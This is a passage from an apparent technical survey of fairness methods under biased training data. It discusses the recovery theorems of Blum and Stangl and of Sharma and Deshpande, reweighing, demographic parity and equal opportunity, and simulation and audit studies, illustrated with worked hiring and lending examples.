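Legast and colleagues had expected the equal opportunity version to retain some of the bias, since the measure uses the recorded labels. That version's success makes more sense if the bias only turns favourable labels into unfavourable ones. Everyone still recorded as suitable is then truly suitable, and if the errors are random, these people are representative of all suitable people in their group. The fair rule in the 400-person example accepts 80% of them, the same share as among all truly suitable people. The biased labels distort only the rule's false positive rate, which would explain why enforcing equalized odds did so much worse. In the student records the errors fall mostly on students near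 the pass mark, so this explanation is only approximate.

Under malicious selection in the same course, reweighing and leaving out the sensitive attribute improved both accuracy and fairness on the original test data. Two versions of reject option classification did too, one for equal opportunity and one for average odds (the average of the groups' differences in true and false positive rates). This also fits the theory, because removing people at random within each combination of group and label does not change a rule's error rates. But on the distorted test data, these methods seemed to reduce accuracy without narrowing the parity gap.

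Massaging and the demographic parity version of reject option classification reduced the parity gap on the distorted data, but on the original data they had introduced bias against women. This version of reject option classification had been among the best methods under label bias in the same course, which is strong evidence that the type of bias matters when choosing a method.

### Which predictions held

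The table compares the main predictions of the matching proposal with the three experiments in which researchers controlled the bias. It omits the school dataset because nobody knows exactly how the guesses in it were wrong.

| Prediction | Wick's simulation | Favier's simulation | Student records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under label bias, closing the parity gap improves accuracy on the true labels | Yes | Yes, for adversarial debiasing | Depends on the method |
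| Under selection bias, closing the gap in predictions on the biased data overshoots | Yes | Yes, for adversarial debiasing | Yes |
| Computing the gap on an unbiased sample prevents the overshoot | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reweighing corrects selection bias | No | No | Yes, under malicious selection |

The overshoot is the best-supported prediction. It appeared with a penalty, with an adversary and with changes to finished decisions, on both simulated and real features. A practitioner who suspects selection bias has good reason to avoid minimising the parity gap on the biased records, even without knowing how strong the bias is.

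The prediction about label bias needs a qualification because methods that reached demographic parity in different ways had very different accuracy, although parity was a useful target when base rates were equal. Grouping methods by the measure they optimise would put massaging and the demographic parity version of reject option classification together, although one was among the worst choices in the science course and the other among the best. A practitioner would also need to know whether a method preserves the recorded overall rate, and how far the bias has moved that rate from the true one.

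The evidence on reweighing conflicts. The theory explains why it should work under selection bias, and it did work on the student records, but it failed in both simulations and nobody has established why. Until someone does, practitioners should test it on data with a known selection bias before relying on it. The unlabelled sample worked well in the only experiment that used it, but it still needs a test on real records.

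## The equal opportunity constraint when examples are missing and labels are wrong

In the student records, the version of reject option classification that aims for equal opportunity was among the best methods under label bias and also did well under malicious selection. A 2019 theorem by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl gives a reason to expect this. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, they studied which fairness constraints let a learner find the best classifier from biased training records. Of the methods they compared, only equal opportunity worked when suitable people were missing, when their labels were wrong, and when both happened at once.

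### The model and what counts as recovery

Blum and Stangl begin with an ideal classifier, h*, which may use a different rule for each group but accepts the same share p of both. A person's true label differs from h*'s prediction with probability η, which doesn't depend on the person's features. A person therefore has a 1 − η chance of being suitable if h* accepts them and an η chance if it rejects them. Because η is below one half, h* is the Bayes optimal classifier, the one with the lowest possible error on the fair distribution. The groups have equal base rates, but conditional independence may fail because the two rules can differ.

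Bias then affects only the disadvantaged group, group 0. Some of its members go missing, and the process marks some of its remaining suitable members as unsuitable. The 400 job applicants from the earlier example fit this model if h* accepts every high scorer:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the 400 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of each group that h* accepts | 1/2 |
| η | Chance that a true label disagrees with h* | 0.2 |
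| r | Group 0's share of the population | 1/2 |
| β₁ | Chance that a suitable member of group 0 stays in the records | 1/2 under selection bias, otherwise 1 |
| β₀ | Chance that an unsuitable member of group 0 stays in the records | 1 |
| u | Chance that a suitable member of group 0 gets the wrong label | 1/2 under label bias, otherwise 0 |

The learner has only the biased records. Among the classifiers that satisfy a fairness constraint on those records, it picks the one with the fewest errors on them. It recovers h* if, given unlimited data, the classifier it picks makes the same decision as h* about everyone.

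The learner can fail to recover h* in two ways. The bias may distort the fairness measure so that h* violates the constraint and the learner must discard it. Or h* may satisfy the constraint, but a worse classifier may also satisfy it and make fewer errors on the biased records.

Blum and Stangl summarise their results for three methods, which recover h* in these cases:

| Method | Suitable people missing | Suitable people mislabelled | Both |
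|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Yes, under a condition | Yes, under a condition | Yes, under two conditions |
| Equalized odds constraint | Yes, under a condition | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails under label bias because the mislabelled people whom h* accepts count as false positives, as they did for the fair rule among the 400 applicants. Leaving suitable people out of the data doesn't cause this problem, because it doesn't change the false positive rate.

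Blum and Stangl conclude from the contrast between equal opportunity and equalized odds, two very similar measures, that the choice of intervention should depend closely on the type of bias diagnosed. Favier and colleagues later built their proposal on the same idea, but their recommendations for label bias differ. They recommend demographic parity, which Blum and Stangl reject, and reject reweighting, which Blum and Stangl accept.

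### Why equal opportunity survives

The process removes or mislabels suitable members of group 0 at random, so h* accepts the same share of those still marked as suitable as of all suitable members. In both groups that share is

p(1 − η) / (p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η)

or 80% for the 400 applicants. So h* satisfies equal opportunity on the records, however strong the bias. Removing unsuitable people makes no difference either, because equal opportunity ignores them.

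But h* must also make fewer errors on the records than the alternatives. Under label bias, an unconstrained learner would hire only group 1's high scorers. Equal opportunity rules this out, because the learner would then accept 80% of group 1's suitable people and none of group 0's. To reject all of group 0 and still satisfy the constraint, it would also have to reject all of group 1, whose labels are right. Rejecting everyone is 62.5% accurate on the records, compared with 72.5% for h*.

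Blum and Stangl prove that h* needs to be compared with only two other classifiers, one that rejects everyone and one that accepts everyone. Suppose a classifier satisfies equal opportunity but, within a group, accepts some people whom h* rejects and rejects some whom h* accepts. Undoing both differences in the right proportion keeps the true positive rate fixed and reduces the errors on the records. Once the classifier differs from h* in only one direction within each group, equal opportunity requires the difference to be the same in both groups. The error then changes at a constant rate as this difference grows, so it must be lowest either at h* or when the classifier rejects or accepts everyone.

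On the records, h* beats rejecting everyone if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2u) − ηβ₀] > 0

and it beats accepting everyone if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2u)] > 0

In words, when both groups are pooled, most of the people h* accepts must be recorded as suitable, and most of those it rejects must be recorded as unsuitable.

These conditions are easier to meet when the affected group is small, because group 1's correct labels then make up more of the data. If group 0 makes up at most a third of the population, both conditions hold for any η below 1/4, no matter how strong the bias is. If it makes up at most a quarter, they hold for any η below 1/3.

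For the 400 applicants, split evenly between the groups, equal opportunity works as long as the process mislabels fewer than three quarters of group 0's suitable people. Beyond that point, fewer than half of all high scorers have a favourable label, so the learner rejects everyone in both groups, which a practitioner would notice.

### A case that defeats reweighting

The reweighting that Blum and Stangl study increases the weight of only those members of group 0 marked as suitable, until group 0 has the same weighted rate of favourable labels as group 1. Kamiran and Calders's reweighting moves both groups to the overall rate, whereas this leaves everyone's odds too low if suitable people are missing. On the 400 applicants with selection bias, Blum and Stangl's version gives each recorded suitable member of group 0 a weight of 2 and recovers the fair predictions, 0.2 and 0.8, exactly. It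 relies on knowing that group 1's records are unbiased.

Under label bias alone, this reweighting recovers h* for any share of mislabelled people below 100%, whatever the size of the groups. It would therefore work on the 400 applicants even when the process mislabels 90% of group 0's suitable people, where the equal opportunity constraint fails.

But reweighting can fail if both biases act together. Blum and Stangl give an example without noise in which a quarter of each group is suitable. Imagine that group 0 has 240 members, 60 suitable and 180 unsuitable. The process keeps all the suitable members but only a third of the unsuitable ones, and then mislabels half of the suitable ones:

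| Group 0 | In truth | Still in the records | Marked as suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, accepted by h* | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Unsuitable, rejected by h* | 180 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 120 | 30 |

The records mark 30 of 120 people as suitable, which is 25%, the same rate as in group 1. The two biases have cancelled out in the overall rate, so reweighting changes nothing. But among the 60 people whom h* accepts, the records now mark 30 as suitable and 30 as unsuitable. The learner has no reason to prefer accepting them to rejecting them. If the process mislabelled slightly more than half of the suitable people, or kept slightly fewer than a third of the unsuitable ones, the learner would reject all of group 0. (Blum and Stangl also suggest removing some suitable people to tip the balance, but on its own this would tip it towards h*.)

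In this example, h* still satisfies equal opportunity because it accepts everyone whom the records mark as suitable in either group. The example also shows that equal rates of favourable labels are not evidence of unbiased records. An auditor who compared only those rates would find no difference between the groups, even though half of group 0's suitable people have the wrong label.

### Demographic parity depends on who is in the sample

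Blum and Stangl leave demographic parity out of their summary because they consider it inadequate even without noise. In their counterexample, half of each group is suitable, the classifier h* is always right, and half of group 0's suitable people are missing from the data. On the remaining records, h* accepts a third of group 0 and half of group 1, so it violates demographic parity.

This is correct for missing people, and Favier and colleagues prove the same distortion. Under selection bias, a parity constraint on the records would also lead to wrong decisions about the 400 applicants. The learned rule would accept all the high scorers and one in six of group 0's low scorers. Applied to everyone, it would accept 58% of group 0 and 50% of group 1.

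For label bias, however, Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has similar limitations but give no proof or example. This is not true in their own model, where mislabelling removes no one from the records and changes no one's features, so h* still accepts a share p of each group and satisfies parity.

Demographic parity recovers h* if every other classifier that accepts equal shares of both groups makes more errors on the records. This is true, for example, when there is no noise, group 0 makes up a third of the population, and the process mislabels half of group 0's suitable people. On the records, h* then appears to be wrong only about the mislabelled people, who make up p/6 of the data. Rejecting everyone is wrong about everyone marked as suitable, which is 2p/3 from group 1 and p/6 from group 0, or 5p/6 in total. Accepting everyone makes the same errors as h* and is also wrong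 about all the unsuitable people. Accepting any other equal share of both groups is worse than h* too, because it means rejecting suitable members of group 1 or accepting unsuitable people.

The same reasoning works with noise. Under label bias alone, demographic parity and equal opportunity recover h* under exactly the same condition:

1 − 2η > 2r(1 − η)u

If some unsuitable people also get favourable labels, demographic parity is safer than equal opportunity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) shows that the true positive rate on the records is then a mixture of the real true positive and false positive rates. Suppose the process labels half of group 0's suitable applicants as unsuitable and 10% of its unsuitable applicants as suitable. The records would then mark 42 high scorers and 18 low scorers in group 0 as suitable. On these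 records, h* would have a true positive rate of 70% in group 0 and 80% in group 1. It would violate equal opportunity but still satisfy demographic parity, and a learner constrained by demographic parity would recover it. Equal opportunity's success in Blum and Stangl's model therefore depends on the label errors going in only one direction.

Sharma and Deshpande also give conditions under which they say demographic parity recovers h* from data with any mixture of missing and mislabelled people. Without noise or wrong labels, these conditions hold as long as the records keep some suitable and some unsuitable members of group 0. Demographic parity would then succeed in Blum and Stangl's counterexample, where h* doesn't even satisfy the constraint.

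The explanation is that Sharma and Deshpande's proof measures parity on the original population, using its features and group sizes to calculate acceptance rates. One step in the proof relies on each group's acceptance rate being the same before and after the bias. Mislabelling doesn't change the rate, but in the counterexample it falls from a half to a third. So their theorem doesn't apply to a learner that measures parity on the biased records, although it agrees with the condition above when nobody is missing.

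The theorem more closely describes a learner that measures parity on a separate, unbiased sample, as in Wick's simulation, but the match isn't exact because Sharma and Deshpande also average the learner's errors over the original population. If the learner counts errors on the biased records and measures parity on an unbiased sample, Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are sufficient for recovery, as long as the process mislabels at most half of group 0's suitable people. For the 400 applicants with selection bias, this learner hires exactly the high scorers.

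The dispute over demographic parity is therefore about whether anyone is missing from the data and where the practitioner measures the gap. The results support Favier and colleagues on both kinds of bias. They also extend the earlier argument about label bias by showing that, in this model, the learner makes the same decisions as h* rather than only keeping it among the candidates.

### Right decisions with wrong scores

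Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting repairs label bias, while Favier and colleagues write that reweighing fails to do so. They disagree partly because their weights differ, but mainly because Blum and Stangl want to recover the right yes-or-no decisions and Favier and colleagues want to recover the whole distribution of predicted probabilities.

For the 400 applicants with label bias, Blum and Stangl's method gives a weight of 3 to the members of group 0 recorded as suitable. The group's predictions become 0.25 for low scorers and 0.67 for high scorers, instead of the fair 0.20 and 0.80. Both are on the correct side of 0.5, so, as with Kamiran and Calders's weights, the decisions are right even though the predictions are not. That is enough for a firm that hires everyone above 0.5, but a bank that sets interest rates by predicted risk, or a hospital that ranks patients for a limited number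 of places, also needs accurate predictions.

The decisions come out right partly because the model assumes that nobody's chance of being suitable lies between η and 1 − η. Real applicants would have chances in that range. Suppose 20% of each group is suitable and the process mislabels half of group 0's suitable people. Reweighting would then reject members of group 0 unless their true chance of being suitable was above about 62%, while the threshold for group 1 would stay at 50%. This makes no difference if nobody in group 0 has a chance between 50% and 62%, but if many do, reweighting repairs only part of the damage to the decisions.

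### Less uniform populations

Sharma and Deshpande try to extend the result on equal opportunity to more realistic populations. They begin by combining the effects of the two biases in one formula. If q is the true chance that a member of group 0 is suitable, the recorded chance is

(1 − u)q / (q + c(1 − q)), where c = β₀/β₁

The formula reduces to the straight line for label bias when c is 1, and to the odds relation for selection bias when u is 0. It never reverses the order of two people in the group. The best classifier under equal opportunity therefore still applies one threshold to each group's true chances, and it matches h* if both thresholds fall in the gap between η and 1 − η. With this approach, they prove that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

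Their first extension allows the noise to vary from person to person, up to a maximum. They require equal base rates and say that h* then satisfies equal opportunity, but this doesn't follow. Suppose half of each group is suitable and h* accepts half of each group, but it is wrong about 10% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Then h* accepts 90% of the suitable people in group 0 and only 80% in group 1. It violates equal opportunity even on perfect data, so the constrained learner can't reach it however much data it has. The extension must also assume equal true positive rates.

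To cover any distribution, Sharma and Deshpande then consider a classifier that may abstain when a person's chance is too close to 50%. (Reject option classification, by contrast, changes uncertain decisions instead of withholding them.) If the same two inequalities hold and the best such classifier satisfies equal opportunity among the people it decides on, the equal opportunity learner makes the same decisions about them. The guarantee doesn't cover people in the uncertain band, who could be half of all applicants, and a fairness constraint probably matters most for them.

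Another extension covers learners that can only choose from a limited set of rules, such as linear ones. It assumes that the best rule in the set is fair and stays the best when everyone's label probabilities change slightly, by an amount that depends on a number ε. The theorem also requires suitable and unsuitable members of group 0 to stay in the records at nearly the same rate, with β₁ between (1 − ε)β₀ and (1 + ε)β₀. Sharma and Deshpande present the result as recovery from extreme under-representation, and with their illustrative ε of 0.05 the process could remove 90% of the group, but only if it removed almost the same share of suitable and unsuitable people. This is hardly selection bias as Favier and colleagues use the term. The theorem is more useful for label bias. If nobody is missing and group 0 makes up a fifth of the population, it allows the process to mislabel up to a quarter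 of the suitable people.

Sharma and Deshpande also consider bias that acts repeatedly, as when data pass through several stages, and derive a limit on the number of rounds after which recovery is possible. This limit conflicts with their own result for a single round. For example, suppose η and r are both 0.2 and the only bias removes 90% of group 0's unsuitable people from the data. The limit would rule out recovery after even one round, yet both inequalities that they prove sufficient for recovery hold comfortably. The limit is therefore not a reliable way to decide how long a correction will last.

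### Shifts in group composition

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, start from the bias rather than the method. They assume that the training data contain the wrong proportions of each group, but that any given classifier performs as well on a given group in the training data as on that group in the population where it will be used.

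The first constraint to consider requires equal average loss, such as equal error rates, in both groups. Suppose an unconstrained classifier misclassifies 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and the constrained one misclassifies 18% of each. The constrained classifier is more accurate overall only if the majority makes up less than 60% of the population in deployment. Enforcing the constraint can therefore reduce accuracy if the minority is only slightly under-represented in the training data.

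Maity and colleagues prove that a learner constrained by equalized odds can recover the best classifier however much the mix of groups among people with a given label differs between the training data and the target population. The proof assumes that the best classifier itself satisfies equalized odds in the target population, and that the overall share of people with each label is the same in the training data as in that population.

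Among the 400 applicants, removing half of group 0's suitable people reduces the overall share of suitable people from 50% to 43%, which breaks the condition on labels. Removing half of group 1's unsuitable people too restores the share to 50%. This is also the case in which Kamiran and Calders's reweighing recovers the fair predictions exactly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Blum and Stangl's theorem covers some cases that break it. The best classifier may outperform the others by enough to remain best after a moderate shift in the labels. But Maity and colleagues construct a case in which the best classifier is fair, yet enforcing fairness on badly skewed training data makes the learner choose a worse classifier.

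To test the theory on real data, they trained two logistic regressions on COMPAS, a set of records of American defendants, divided into four groups by race and sex. One model had a strict equalized odds constraint and the other a loose one. Over 100 random splits, they scored both models on test data with the original mix of groups and on test data with all four groups equally common and the overall label rates unchanged.

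| Accuracy on COMPAS | Equal-sized groups | Original mix of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Strict constraint | 65.2% | 66.0% |
| Loose constraint | 63.4% | 66.8% |

The strict constraint gained 1.8 points on the balanced test data and lost 0.8 points on the original mix. Maity and colleagues found the same pattern on Adult, a census income dataset. The reversal resembles the one Wick and colleagues found with biased labels, but here both tests used the same labels, with rearrest as the measure of reoffending. The result therefore shows that a constraint can help when group sizes change, but provides no evidence about wrong labels.

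### How much data the theorem needs

All these theorems assume unlimited data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) presents software that adds chosen biases to training data and scores the resulting models on clean data. The paper uses it to test Blum and Stangl's result for equalized odds when suitable members of the disadvantaged group are missing.

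They simulated people with three features, put 20% of them in the disadvantaged group and set η at 0.4. They trained a logistic regression with seven parameters under an equalized odds constraint and measured how often it made the same decision as the Bayes optimal classifier on unbiased test data. They repeated each simulation 50 times.

| Training examples | Average agreement with the Bayes optimal classifier |
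|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

These averages cover all the levels of bias that Akpinar and colleagues tested. With 300 examples and 90% of the suitable people in the disadvantaged group missing, agreement within that group was only about 64%. With 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model was closer to the Bayes optimal classifier than a constrained one whenever 20% or fewer of those people were missing. An organisation with a few thousand records and a mild bias could therefore do better without the constraint.

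The simulation was a hard test, because with η at 0.4 even the best classifier is right only 60% of the time. Less noisy labels would presumably require fewer examples. The choice of algorithm may also have mattered, although a method that adjusts thresholds after training gave similar results. Akpinar and colleagues used settings that satisfy Blum and Stangl's condition, but they omit the term −η when they state it. Without that term, the inequality holds for every noise rate below one half, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the theorem needs no condition on noise or group size.

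The method also broke down when Akpinar and colleagues made the base rates unequal. The Bayes optimal classifier accepted 50% of the disadvantaged group and 80% of the other, and 40% of the disadvantaged group's suitable people were missing. Agreement within the disadvantaged group fell to 42.3%, even with 30,000 training examples. The method failed because the Bayes optimal classifier violates the constraint even without bias. By the formula for the true positive rate, with η at 0.4, it finds 60% of suitable people in the disadvantaged group and 86% in the other. Equal opportunity would fail for the same reason. Anyone who relies on the theorem is therefore assuming equal base rates, as with demographic parity.

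Akpinar and colleagues found that agreement also fell under label bias. This confirms Blum and Stangl's result that equalized odds fails when people are mislabelled. It is not evidence against equal opportunity, because Akpinar and colleagues use "EO" for equalized odds, while other researchers use it for equal opportunity.

### An audit of standard methods

Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested a wider range of methods under the same biases. They trained nine fairness methods on four real datasets and one simulated one. For each dataset they created 110 settings, 100 with different combinations of missing suitable and unsuitable people and ten with different levels of label bias. They trained every method five times in each setting and scored it on the original test data.

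Many methods became much less accurate and less fair as the bias increased. Ordinary logistic regression stayed relatively stable and was often fairer than methods designed for fairness. The most stable methods were Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, Jiang and Nachum's repeated reweighting, and exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of classifiers on reweighted data and chooses among them at random for each decision. Grid search, a version of exponentiated gradient that outputs a single classifier, was very unstable. Akpinar and colleagues had used grid search in their main experiment, which may have contributed to that experiment's weak results on small samples.

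Stability here means that error and unfairness changed little as the bias grew, so a method with consistently mediocre results could also be stable. However, Sharma and colleagues found that the three stable methods often had some of the lowest average errors or gaps. For reweighing, they also prove that the weighted loss on data with missing people stays within constant factors of the ordinary loss on the original data. The factors depend on α, the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. Even in the best case, when all four combinations are equally common, the weighted loss may be anywhere from a quarter of the original loss to four times the original loss.

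The theorem limits the trained classifier's loss on the original data. With unlimited training data, that loss is at most 16/α³ times the lowest possible loss. If the best classifier is wrong about 5% of people, the theorem would allow an error rate of 80% when α = 1. The bound rules out complete collapse when nearly everyone in one combination is missing and the best error is very small, but it is too loose to explain the good results in the experiments. It also doesn't cover label bias.

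The audit adds to the conflicting evidence on reweighing, which failed under selection bias in the simulations by Wick and Favier but worked on the student records. Sharma and colleagues used the original benchmark labels as the truth, and base rates in real benchmarks often differ between groups, so their results don't test the theorem directly. They also set the constrained methods to equalized odds wherever they could choose. Neither this audit nor the sandbox experiment tested a learner under the equal opportunity constraint, which Blum and Stangl recommend. Legast and colleagues have come closest so far, using the student records to test equal opportunity enforced by adjusting decisions after training.

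## Simulations of historical bias, measurement bias and proxies

The theory behind the matching proposal covers wrong labels and missing people. A dataset can also be biased when every label is right and nobody is missing, and researchers have used simulations to study which corrections work in that case.

Historical bias is a real difference between groups that past injustice produced. If employers have long discriminated against women, a bank's records may accurately show women's lower incomes, which may lead women to default more often. Measurement bias is a systematic gap between a recorded value and the quantity it stands for. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of judging job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts maternity leave against women. If the label itself is mismeasured, measurement bias amounts to label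 bias.

A proxy is a feature that reveals a person's group, such as a first name or a postcode. Proxies need not contain errors, but they cause the redlining effect described earlier. (Researchers also use the word for any stand-in, such as health costs for health needs.)

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, relates historical and measurement bias to the spaces that Friedler and colleagues described. Measurement bias arises between people's actual qualities and the measurements of them. Historical bias arises earlier, between the talents people could have developed and those they did. Calling a difference historical bias therefore requires a moral judgement that the groups would have been equal without unfair treatment. Someone who considers the existing differences legitimate would call the same data unbiased.

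### Identical credit scores, opposite effects of parity

Suppose 400 people apply to a bank for a loan, 200 from each of two groups. In group 1, 50 people have each of the credit scores 40, 50, 60 and 70. Of these, 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% would repay, respectively. In group 0, every recorded score is 10 points lower, so 50 people have each of the scores 30, 40, 50 and 60.

Measurement bias could explain this if group 0's finances are as good as everyone else's but the scoring formula wrongly deducts 10 points from each member's score. Historical bias could explain it if the scores are right and past discrimination has left the group with smaller savings. In that case, its members repay as often as anyone else with the same score, and nobody with a score of 30 repays.

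The bank lends to everyone with a score of at least 60. To close the parity gap, it could lower the threshold for group 0 to 50.

| Group and threshold | Approved | Good borrowers approved | Bad borrowers approved | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, threshold 60 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group 0, measurement bias, threshold 60 | 25% | 45% | 5% | 90% |
| Group 0, measurement bias, threshold 50 | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
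| Group 0, historical bias, threshold 60 | 25% | 64% | 10% | 70% |
| Group 0, historical bias, threshold 50 | 50% | 91% | 34% | 50% |

Under measurement bias, the lower threshold cancels the deduction. The bank approves the same people as it would with correct scores, so every measure in the table becomes equal between the groups, and overall accuracy rises from 75% to 80%. Under historical bias, the lower threshold closes the parity gap but opens gaps in other measures in the opposite direction, and accuracy falls from 81% to 76%. Equal opportunity would require approving only 40% of group 0. Parity and equal opportunity conflict here because the groups' true repayment rates differ.

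Whether the lower threshold helps borrowers also depends on the type of bias. In another chapter of the thesis, Baumann and co-authors give illustrative values for how a lending decision affects the applicant: +10 for a loan the applicant repays, −5 for a default, −1 for rejecting someone who would have repaid, and 0 for rejecting someone who would have defaulted. Under measurement bias, lending to the 50 members of group 0 with a score of 50 leaves them 310 better off in total than rejecting them would. Under historical bias, it leaves them 10 worse off, because 35 of the 50 default.

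The bank can't distinguish measurement bias from historical bias using credit scores alone, but it can using repayment records. Under measurement bias, 70% of group 0's members with a score of 50 repay, compared with 30% of group 1's. Under historical bias, the rate is 30% in both groups. An ordinary model given the sensitive attribute would learn the difference between groups under measurement bias and correct the scores without any fairness method.

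Leaving out the attribute would prevent that correction. Half of the people with a score of 50 repay, and a model that can't see their group must treat them all alike. Whether it accepts or rejects them, group 0's approval rate is 25 points below group 1's. In Baumann's simulations, removing the sensitive attribute could likewise introduce unfairness if a feature was mismeasured. For label bias, by contrast, leaving out the attribute was often among the better remedies.

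Parity repairs all the measures only because the bank's formula deducts the same amount from everyone in group 0. Random errors destroy information that no threshold can restore. In the earlier example of 400 job applicants, if the test recorded a random half of group 0's high scorers as low scorers, the firm would have to hire all of the group's recorded high scorers and a third of its recorded low scorers to reach parity. It would then hire only 60% of the group's suitable people, compared with 80% in group 1.

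### Bias on Demand

Bias on Demand is a simulator that Baumann built with four researchers from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, use it for loan applications and set out its equations. In a slightly simplified notation, where d is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else, the true values are

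R = R₀ − h₁·d

S = a·R − b·Q − h₂·d + noise

Y = 1 if S > c

Here R is income, Q is the part of the city where the person lives, S is a creditworthiness score and Y is whether the person would repay. Q also depends on income and group. The constants h₁ and h₂ set the amount of historical bias. Measurement bias then distorts the recorded versions:

recorded R = R − m₁·d + noise

recorded S = S − m₂·d + noise

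The recorded label is 1 if the recorded score exceeds c. Deleting income from the training data simulates an omitted variable, and changing the group's share of the sample simulates poor representation.

The constants h₂ and m₂ enter the recorded score in the same way. Apart from the extra noise, subtracting 2 points as historical bias therefore produces the same records as subtracting 2 points as measurement bias. The two cases differ only in whether the recorded label is true, which no analysis of the records can determine.

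The difference also matters for the 400 job applicants, whose records mark only 50 of group 0's 200 members as suitable. Judged by these records, hiring only group 1's high scorers is more accurate than hiring all the high scorers. That result is wrong if the records wrongly mark another 50 suitable members of group 0 as unsuitable, but it is right if past injustice denied those 50 the training they needed, because the records are then true.

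Favier and colleagues' framework can handle historical bias if the fair distribution describes a world without the injustice. The mathematics of label bias then applies, but accuracy is measured against people as they would have been in that world. That could suit a university that judges potential, but it suits a bank less well because borrowers have to repay from their actual incomes.

Baumann and co-authors tested corrections that adjust a trained model's decisions, mainly by giving each group its own threshold. The corrections worked under several types of bias and didn't necessarily reduce accuracy, but they failed when the label was mismeasured. This failure is expected for equal opportunity and other measures that use the label. Many of the measures could not be satisfied together, and in many experiments demographic parity reduced accuracy more than the alternatives did.

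### Five lending strategies whose ranking changes

Lee and colleagues simulated 20,000 loan applicants who arrive over successive quarters. After the first quarter, the bank learns who repays only among the people it approves, so selection affects the data in every run. They compared five strategies, all based on logistic regression:

- The baseline follows the model's predictions.
- Random exploration also lends to some applicants about whom the bank is unsure.
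- Weighted exploration favours the unsure cases with the best predicted chance of repaying.
- Uncertainty-aware exploration picks applicants whose confidence interval overlaps the decision threshold.
- Counterfactual utility trains the model on estimated profits from rejected applicants as well as observed profits.

The simulations varied one bias at a time and measured the gaps between groups on the true repayment outcomes. Counterfactual utility ranked well when historical or measurement bias affected the label, but it ranked worst when measurement bias affected income. Its estimates for rejected applicants rely on the distorted incomes. Weighted exploration had the smallest gap in false positive rates under measurement bias in income.

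The strategies also ranked differently under historical bias in the label than under measurement bias in the label. The baseline had the smallest accuracy gap between groups under historical bias, while counterfactual utility brought that gap close to zero under measurement bias. No strategy was best in every simulation, and all five left large gaps when the simulated proxy interacted with group membership.

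The benefit of counterfactual utility is uncertain. Lee and colleagues say in the main text that it improved fairness at little or no cost in profit, but in their appendix it's consistently the least profitable strategy. The training formula they print may explain part of this. It credits the bank with the profit the model predicts on loans the bank didn't make, so the model can raise its score by predicting higher profits from the people it rejects.

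These results extend the proposal to match mitigation methods to types of bias, since the best strategy depended on the type. They don't test matching by fairness measure, because none of the five strategies optimises one.

*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) comes closer to testing the whole proposal. The researchers built a toolkit of twelve fairness methods and a series of artificial medical datasets, each with a bias that a particular method should correct. On these data, single methods reduced the equalized odds gap by an average of 1.75 percentage points and the parity gap by 1.53 points. Combining methods roughly doubled these gains but reduced accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 0.4 for single methods.

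They then tried the methods on records of 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, to predict strokes within two years. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single method reduced the equalized odds gap, and 27.4% reduced the parity gap. On average, single methods increased the equalized odds gap by 7.2 points and the parity gap by 6.1 points. Combinations of methods increased each gap by about 16 points on average, although a few combinations beat every method used alone.

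Souligne and colleagues didn't first identify which biases affected the stroke data, so their results show how rarely an unmatched method helps, not that matching fails. They also measured the gaps using the recorded diagnoses. If those diagnoses are biased, some of the apparent failures could be improvements, and some of the apparent successes could be harmful.

### Wrong labels do more harm than a missing group

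*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compares underrepresentation with label bias on seven real datasets, five tabular and two of medical images. The models' inputs exclude the sensitive attribute. The experiments either remove some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data or flip some or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. The test data stay unchanged.

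The table gives the equal opportunity gap in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows proxy strength, measured as the area under the ROC curve for predicting a person's group from the other features, where 50% is chance.

| Dataset and attribute | No added bias | Whole group removed | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
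| Adult (income), sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 93% |
| Adult (income), marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 99% |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 69% |
| Crime (local crime rates), race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 98% |
| Folktables (employment), race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 68% |
| German (credit), age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 79% |
| NIH (chest X-rays), sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 99.8% |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin images), skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 89% |

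Removing the whole group changed the gap by at most 7 points, except on Adult with sex as the attribute. Flipping all the labels widened the gap by more than 25 points on four of the eight rows, all four of which had strong proxies. When the experimenters removed the features most closely related to the attribute, flipping the labels had less effect on the gap.

When the proxies are weak, a model without the sensitive attribute treats the two groups largely alike, so wrong labels in one group lower its predictions for both. The gap between the groups can therefore be small even when the wrong labels do harm. On Folktables, for instance, the model found fewer of the advantaged group's positive cases as more labels were flipped in the other group.

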